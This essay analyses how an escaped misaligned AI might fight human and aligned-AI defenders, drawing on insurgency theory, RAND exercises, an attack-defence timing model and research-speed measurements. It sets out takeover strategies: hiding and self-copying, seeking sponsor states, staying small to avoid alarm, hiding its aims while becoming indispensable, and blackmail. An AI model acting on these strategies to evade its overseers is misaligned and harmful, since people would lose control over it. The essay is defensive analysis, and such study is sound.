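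Human institutions may be the best cover. A village council, a regiment or a group of old colleagues can plan in a room without phones, and an opponent would have to infer their decisions from their actions. But an AI inside the telephone network might learn far more about people than Lyall and Wilson's mechanised armies could. Connable and Libicki found that civilians' willingness to report insurgents usually reflected how well the government was protecting them. An AI that could listen through people's devices would learn about insurgents whether or not people chose to report them. Meeting in person without phones removes that source but makes the defenders slower.

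### The misaligned AI as the insurgent

A misaligned AI that had just escaped its operators would have fewer resources than its opponents, so it would be the side with the guerrilla's advantages.

An AI in hiding would be able to copy itself in minutes, an advantage no guerrilla has had, since a new fighter takes about twenty years to grow up. Adding growth to Deitchman's first equation gives dG/dt = (c − aR)G, where G is the number of copies, c is the rate at which the AI copies itself, and aR is the rate at which the defenders remove copies. If aR is less than c, the number grows however few copies there were at the start. If copies would otherwise double every week, the defenders have to find half of them every week to keep the number steady.

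Copies need somewhere to run, however. The most capable models need racks of specialised chips, so the AI's full-strength copies would have to hide mostly in data centres, where the owners can see the electricity use and the bills. Weaker copies could spread much further. Copies of one program are also more alike than guerrillas are, so capturing one may show the defenders how to recognise the others, unless the AI rewrites itself as it spreads.

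RAND's figures on sanctuary are mildly encouraging for the defenders. An AI hiding on hacked computers has hosts who never agreed to shelter it, and human insurgents with unwilling hosts did no better than average. A willing host is the greater danger. A government or company might knowingly shelter the AI in return for its work, much as the Spaniards in Mexico found local allies with their own reasons to help. The AI would then have a sponsor, and insurgents with a state sponsor won two out of three decided cases.

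A misaligned AI might also gain from staying small. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents didn't need to be militarily strong to win, and that strength could backfire by alarming the government into a greater effort, as happened to the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. An AI that understood this would have a reason to avoid any attack big enough to unite its enemies.

### Not knowing who is attacking

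*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this kind of crisis, run at RAND four times in spring 2025 with different players each time. They played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun taking over factories.

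The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If an AI had done it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so an AI could hide behind the other suspects as well as inside computers, and in the exercise it gained a week that way. The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres the attacker might have entered, and planning how to stop dangerous robots.

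Many players thought existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible once it had spread so far. They wanted ways to shut down particular systems, manual backups, secure communications, faster analysis of AI models and a plan written in advance. Their views are informed opinion more than evidence about what an AI could do, since the designers had written the AI's spread into the scenario. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs, and analysts filled the rest.

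### Searching for an AI that has spread

Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), also from RAND, covers a worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. It assesses three measures, all of which the United States could take alone, quickly and worldwide.

**Nuclear explosions in space** would send out an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centers may weaken it a lot. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. People would also lose the electricity and communications they need to keep fighting the AI, which might have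 backups.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a misaligned AI to spread and coordinate its copies. But the internet has no central switch. It runs over hundreds of undersea cables, more than a thousand exchange points and many private links, and much of it is outside American control. Some methods would disable only services such as website names, which people rely on but a capable AI could do without. No method would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied.

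**Other AI programs** could be used against the rogue AI. One type would multiply and use up computing power so that the rogue AI couldn't have it. Another, which Vermeer calls a hunter/killer AI, would track down the rogue and delete it. He thinks using AI programs is more promising than the other two approaches, but highly speculative.

The hunter is a small-scale version of the lagging defender. It must be able to beat an opponent that obeys no limits while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict. Its advantage is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue would have to gather computing power one device at a time, against resistance. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the hunter's constraints, provided that capability depends on computing power. Barak makes much the same assumption, but Kasparov's win against the crowd is a reason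 to doubt that it holds in every kind of contest.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. His analysis may be too pessimistic because it leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one group of data centres. He says these would probably be better wherever people could identify the targets, though finding the AI would again be the hard part.

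Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing early in resilience to limit what the AI can attack. In a guerrilla war, this would be like protecting the villages instead of hunting the guerrillas. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, responds to another RAND paper optimistic about protecting infrastructure this way. The post points out that such protection would work just as well against a superintelligence that obeyed a criminal or a rogue state, a threat that aligning AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent.

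Governments could also prepare by making it harder for an AI to escape and hide. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better security for model weights, the files of trained parameters needed to run a copy. Keeping track of powerful chips would leave an escaped AI with fewer places to run unnoticed. But if that AI broke into a register of every powerful chip, it would have the locations of the machines running the defender's own AI.

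## Delay: whom time favours

Guerrillas hide so that they can last. Arreguín-Toft calls time the key causal mechanism in his theory. Weak sides won most of the wars in which the two sides' approaches differed. Wars of this kind lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 years for the rest.

These averages don't prove that delay caused the weak sides' victories. Arreguín-Toft does not compare long wars with short ones inside each group, and a strong side that is losing for some other reason, such as a neighbour arming the guerrillas, may also take years to admit defeat. Weak sides lost some long wars too, including the Murid War, which Russia won after 29 years.

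His explanation is still plausible. In a long war, the strong side loses patience, and its leaders are also tempted to attack civilians, because they would lose fewer soldiers than by fighting on and would not have to mobilise reserves or raise taxes. Such attacks can provoke protest at home and intervention from abroad.

Delay helps the weak side, though, only if the strong side is not getting much stronger in the meantime. Measured as population multiplied by troops, American strength rose by nearly half between 1965 and 1968, then fell back. In 1973, when the last American combat troops left Vietnam, the United States had about 212 million people and 2.25 million troops, a product of 477 trillion, compared with 485 trillion in 1965. By this measure, Hanoi did not face a stronger enemy after waiting eight years.

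A misaligned AI probably would get stronger. If its capability doubled just once a year, it would be 29 times as capable at the end of an average mismatched war as at the start. Whether delay still helped the defender would depend on how fast the defender's own AI improved and what the defender could finish building before the attack.

### A race between an attack and a defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of such a race in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. They imagine two AIs that both seek power, one of which develops earlier. The leader wants to disable the follower before it can interfere, and the follower wants to protect itself in time. Three durations decide the outcome:

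- **A**, the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables a rival with no defence.
- **D**, the time the follower needs to plan and set up a defence.
- **L**, the lag between the two.

A fourth duration is the time an AI takes to become independent and able to attack or defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both AIs, so it cancels out. The attack succeeds if A is less than L + D, and the follower survives if A is greater.

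Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes two. The follower can then afford a lag of just under four months. If the leader finds a quicker way to attack, the margin disappears fast:

| Time to attack | Time to defend | Lag the follower can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | under 10 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | under 4 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | under 1 month |
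| 2 months or less | 2 months | none |

If defence takes two months, halving the attack time from six months to three cuts the lag the follower can tolerate from four months to one. If better AI halves the defence time as well, the follower can still tolerate a lag of only two months, so it is worse off unless the lag also shrinks.

The model also shows that Kokotajlo and Davidson's disagreement about a friendly AI six months behind depends on how long an attack takes. If an attack takes two years, in line with Davidson's view, and defence takes one, the friendly AI has six months to spare. Kokotajlo's fear makes sense if an attack takes only a few months. If an attack takes six months and defence takes two, the four-month lag Epoch measured between open and closed models would be slightly too long.

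Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards short attack times. In one illustration, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. They assign probabilities to the six possible orderings of the three durations. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, and those orderings add up to 92 percent. Either side might win in the remaining 8 percent, so the leader's chance of winning is at least 92 percent.

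They also give an example with numbers more favourable to the defender. The attack takes 30 days on average (they give no unit, so days are assumed here), the defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, with some uncertainty around each. The leader's chance of success is then about 0.3 percent. If the average attack time drops to 18 days while the defence and lag stay the same, the leader has an even chance. At 10 days, its chance is about 97 percent.

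### Can a defender be quicker than an attacker?

In computer security, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a program has 100 equally obscure flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random, the defender has only a 1 percent chance of having repaired the flaw the attacker found. A defender who finds 99 of them is in a much better position. So the advantage may shift towards defence as investment grows, which suits a defender with a lot of computing power and some time to use it.

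Having more projects work on similar AI shortens the lag between neighbours in the race. But each extra project is another chance for someone to build a misaligned AI, and makes it harder to agree not to build such systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore doubt that adding projects would make people safer overall.

They assume that both AIs attack and defend at the same speed, though they mention that the constraints on an aligned AI may make it somewhat less capable (an "alignment tax"). The times the two AIs need to become independent then no longer cancel out. Say the misaligned AI needs four months and the aligned one five, and the aligned AI's defence takes three months instead of two. With an attack time of six months, the longest lag the aligned AI can survive falls from four months to two.

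The assumption that a completed defence works for good is more doubtful. It may be nearly true of a mathematical proof that a program is secure, or of lamps that kill airborne viruses. But most defences become less effective as attackers invent new methods, so a follower that finishes one in time may have to start on another while the leader keeps improving.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not recommend the model for a conflict between AI and people. People have no obvious lag or starting date, and the model's assumption that one attack decides the conflict comes from computer security. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect disempowering humanity to look much more like a conventional war. For a lagging defender, the model therefore applies only to the part of the conflict in which one AI tries to disable another.

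### Would the leader wait?

An AI that could attack may still hold back. In a fuller version of the model, each AI weighs its chance of success against what it would lose by failing. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to prefer defence, because its attack is less likely to work and it is more likely to be attacked. Several rivals make the leader more cautious still, since it has to beat all of them before they finish their defences. Secrecy about how far each project has got could therefore delay an attack, although uncertainty about strength has often led to war.

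Offering the leader concessions to delay an attack looks much less promising. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a follower has no reason to make them, since the leader can accept them and attack later. If the leader's chance of winning grows with time, concessions only strengthen the leader. They allow that a leader with much to gain from trade might keep an agreement. The American government could also have broken its word after leaving Vietnam, but it had little wish to go back, and its advantage wasn't growing.

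### What six months is worth

Whether a lag of six months is large depends on how much an AI improves in that time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers one measurement, from a test of how well 20 models choose experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on, such as selecting training data. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the same separate AI always wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a chip made for AI work. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and models were compared with the best human attempt at each problem.

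A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, so a six-month lag means about a fourfold gap in efficiency. The doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, so the gap could be between 2.3-fold and 11.5-fold.

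Before December 2025 the doubling time was 14 months, so a six-month lag meant only about a 1.35-fold gap in efficiency. Even if a follower had stayed exactly six months behind throughout, that gap would have widened a great deal.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of the final result when each model used its full 40 hours. Quality improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up.

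| Lag | Gap in efficiency | Gap in final result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| 4 months | 2.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 1.8 times |

On these trends, a follower six months behind does nearly as well as the leader if it has time to finish, but much worse if the first to reach a given result wins. A defender would therefore want to do as much as possible before a conflict starts, while it still has time to finish.

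The factor of four is not comparable to the five-to-one ratio that makes a war asymmetric, because it compares the hours of chip time needed to reach the same score on research problems, not people and troops. Nobody knows how to convert one into the other, so the fact that four is less than fifty does not show that a defender six months behind is less outmatched than North Vietnam was.

Extra chips would not simply cancel the efficiency advantage either. The test measures experiments run one after another, so a model with twice the efficiency reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware. A defender with four times as many chips could run more experiments at once, but each round would take just as long, so it would have no more rounds to learn from in the same time.

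The side that is behind could make up some of the lag by letting its AI think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It became 1.38 times as efficient, a gain equal to about 1.4 months of progress, but each attempt cost 53 percent more. The estimate is uncertain, and the true gain could be zero.

The research problems were also tidier than a conflict would be, because models could check their progress against a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the two models they tried lost at least half of their efficiency. An attacking AI would rarely have such a score, and neither would a defender. None of the 540 final model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a component new to the research literature, though the same was true of the human experts' submissions.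 The trend is good evidence that AI is getting faster at improving known methods, but much weaker evidence of how fast an AI could invent a weapon nobody has thought of.

If AI became good enough at judging research to speed up its own improvement, a rival that stayed a fixed number of months behind would face a capability gap that grew every month. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its probability of a runaway acceleration from better research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an older example from Nick Bostrom, in which an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it mostly improves itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When it does, a rival six months behind is still three months away from mostly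 improving itself.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as militarily decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had guided bombs, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust, and he stresses that none of this equipment was unfathomable.

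The comparison doesn't show how many months of AI progress equal that gap, which is the hard part, but it does show that delay can be dangerous. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and then mostly waited while the coalition shipped in its army for more than five months and bombed for another five weeks. The delay favoured the coalition because it was still building up its forces.

### A sudden strike or a slow build-up

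How long an attack takes depends on the kind of attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, describes two kinds.

In the sudden kind, which the paper calls a blitz, an AI escapes from the laboratory during development or soon after. It may be far better than people at hacking but only about as good as they are at long-term planning. It attacks power grids, banks and communications, tries to get someone to make a known pathogen, or blackmails people on a large scale. Its immediate aim is to cause enough chaos that it can survive. It then uses payment or threats to get people to build robots and do other physical work for it.

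An AI may attack at poor odds instead of waiting for better ones if it expects its developers to replace it within months. It might also attack early because it overestimates its chances, or because it wants something well short of world control. Defenders probably have their best chance of winning outright against a blitz by an AI that is not yet much more capable than people, because it has had no time to collect resources of its own.

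A gradual attack comes after companies and governments have put the AI to work. The AI makes itself indispensable, hides its aims, and gains control over factories and perhaps robots. It strikes only when it can disable human resistance quickly, for instance with new biological weapons. This attack might take years to prepare, which seems to favour the defender in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, but the defender must still start in time. Suppose the attack takes 36 months to prepare and the defence takes 12. A defender that starts in month 6 finishes with 18 months to spare. If nobody sees a reason to start until month 25, the defence is ready in month 37, one month too late.

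Delaney thinks that if American AI took months or years to become superintelligent, China would probably have time to notice and respond, but an unexpected jump might catch it unawares. He would find such a jump surprising, because progress has been fairly steady. But a rival state is already looking for signs of danger, whereas people who depend on an AI in their daily business have reasons not to look, and the AI has reasons to hide the signs.

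Slow preparation leaves more traces. The Observatory's analysis describes an invented case in which a logistics AI passes its safety tests, then plants copies of itself in other systems and claims that they protect against breakdowns. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, a separate monitor detects too much computing, and people cut off the AI's servers before it can do more. The AI's mistakes are invented too, so the case shows how detection could work but not how often it would.

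### How the law slows the defender

How tightly the law would bind a defending AI depends on the form it takes. The Observatory's analysis considers five:

- A **private security company** can protect its clients' computers but has few rights outside them.
- A **police force** can act more widely, but only after someone has broken a law, and only on its own territory.
- An **army** can act abroad, under the laws of war, and normally not against its own citizens.
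- A **security service** can act in secret, though discovery might start a conflict with another state.
- A **sovereign** AI would run the state or advise its leader, and could do whatever the constitution allows.

These limits delay the defender. If the police cannot act before a crime, the defender must wait for the first crime it can detect, however long the attacker has been preparing. An AI that gained power entirely by persuasion, without breaking any law, would never give the defender a crime to respond to. The owner of a dangerous AI could give permission to stop it, but some owners may not believe it is dangerous, and a few may want it to take over.

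Laws can change quickly after a shock. The US Congress authorised military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A blitz would probably loosen the rules within days or weeks, though that may be too slow against software. A gradual takeover gives legislators no such shock, so legal limits would restrict the defender most when it most needs to act early. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers in advance. According to the Observatory's analysis, such powers could themselves be dangerous and would be hard to pass without public understanding of the risk.

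### If the aligned AI starts first

A head start can make an aligned AI safe even where attacking is much quicker than defending. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack by the second AI succeeds only if the first AI's lead plus the time needed to attack is less than the time needed to build a defence. Suppose an attack takes one month and a defence takes four. Two AIs that start together are both exposed, but an aligned AI with a lead of more than three months has its defence ready before the second AI can strike.

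The lead might also grow too large for a newcomer to overcome. An aligned AI good enough to do AI research and run factories could build up industry and computing power for years, perhaps using resources in space that nobody owns. A misaligned AI that appeared later might match its technology but still have far fewer resources. With its greater resources, the aligned side could search its own software for nearly every flaw a small attacker might find, and protect people from biological weapons with physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation. If a weapon existed that let a tiny group destroy everyone, the larger side would probably discover it first, as Barak also expects, and could try to enforce a ban.

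If two sides start with the same resources and double them every year, the one that started five years earlier will always have 32 times as much as the other. But a newcomer that doubled its resources every six months would catch up in five years. To keep its lead, the early starter has to grow as fast as any rival or stop rivals from growing.

The AI's principals may not let it build large-scale industry in space. The idea would frighten many of them, even if its makers vouched for the AI. Winning their consent could take years, and waiting for it might use up the AI's head start. An AI could also be able to take over the world well before it could build such industry, in which case a misaligned newcomer might arrive too soon for the plan to work.

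Other countries would also have to consent, or at least not interfere. Growth that fast could let one state disarm its rivals, even of their nuclear weapons, and the rivals would foresee this. They might attack the project early, or race to build their own AI with less care about its aims. The leading state would then have to choose between sharing control through an agreement that everyone could check and expanding before anyone could stop it.

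A misaligned AI that came first would gain the same compounding advantage. An aligned AI's head start protects people only if someone solves alignment before anyone builds an AI capable of taking over, and the aligned AI begins expanding while its lead still matters.
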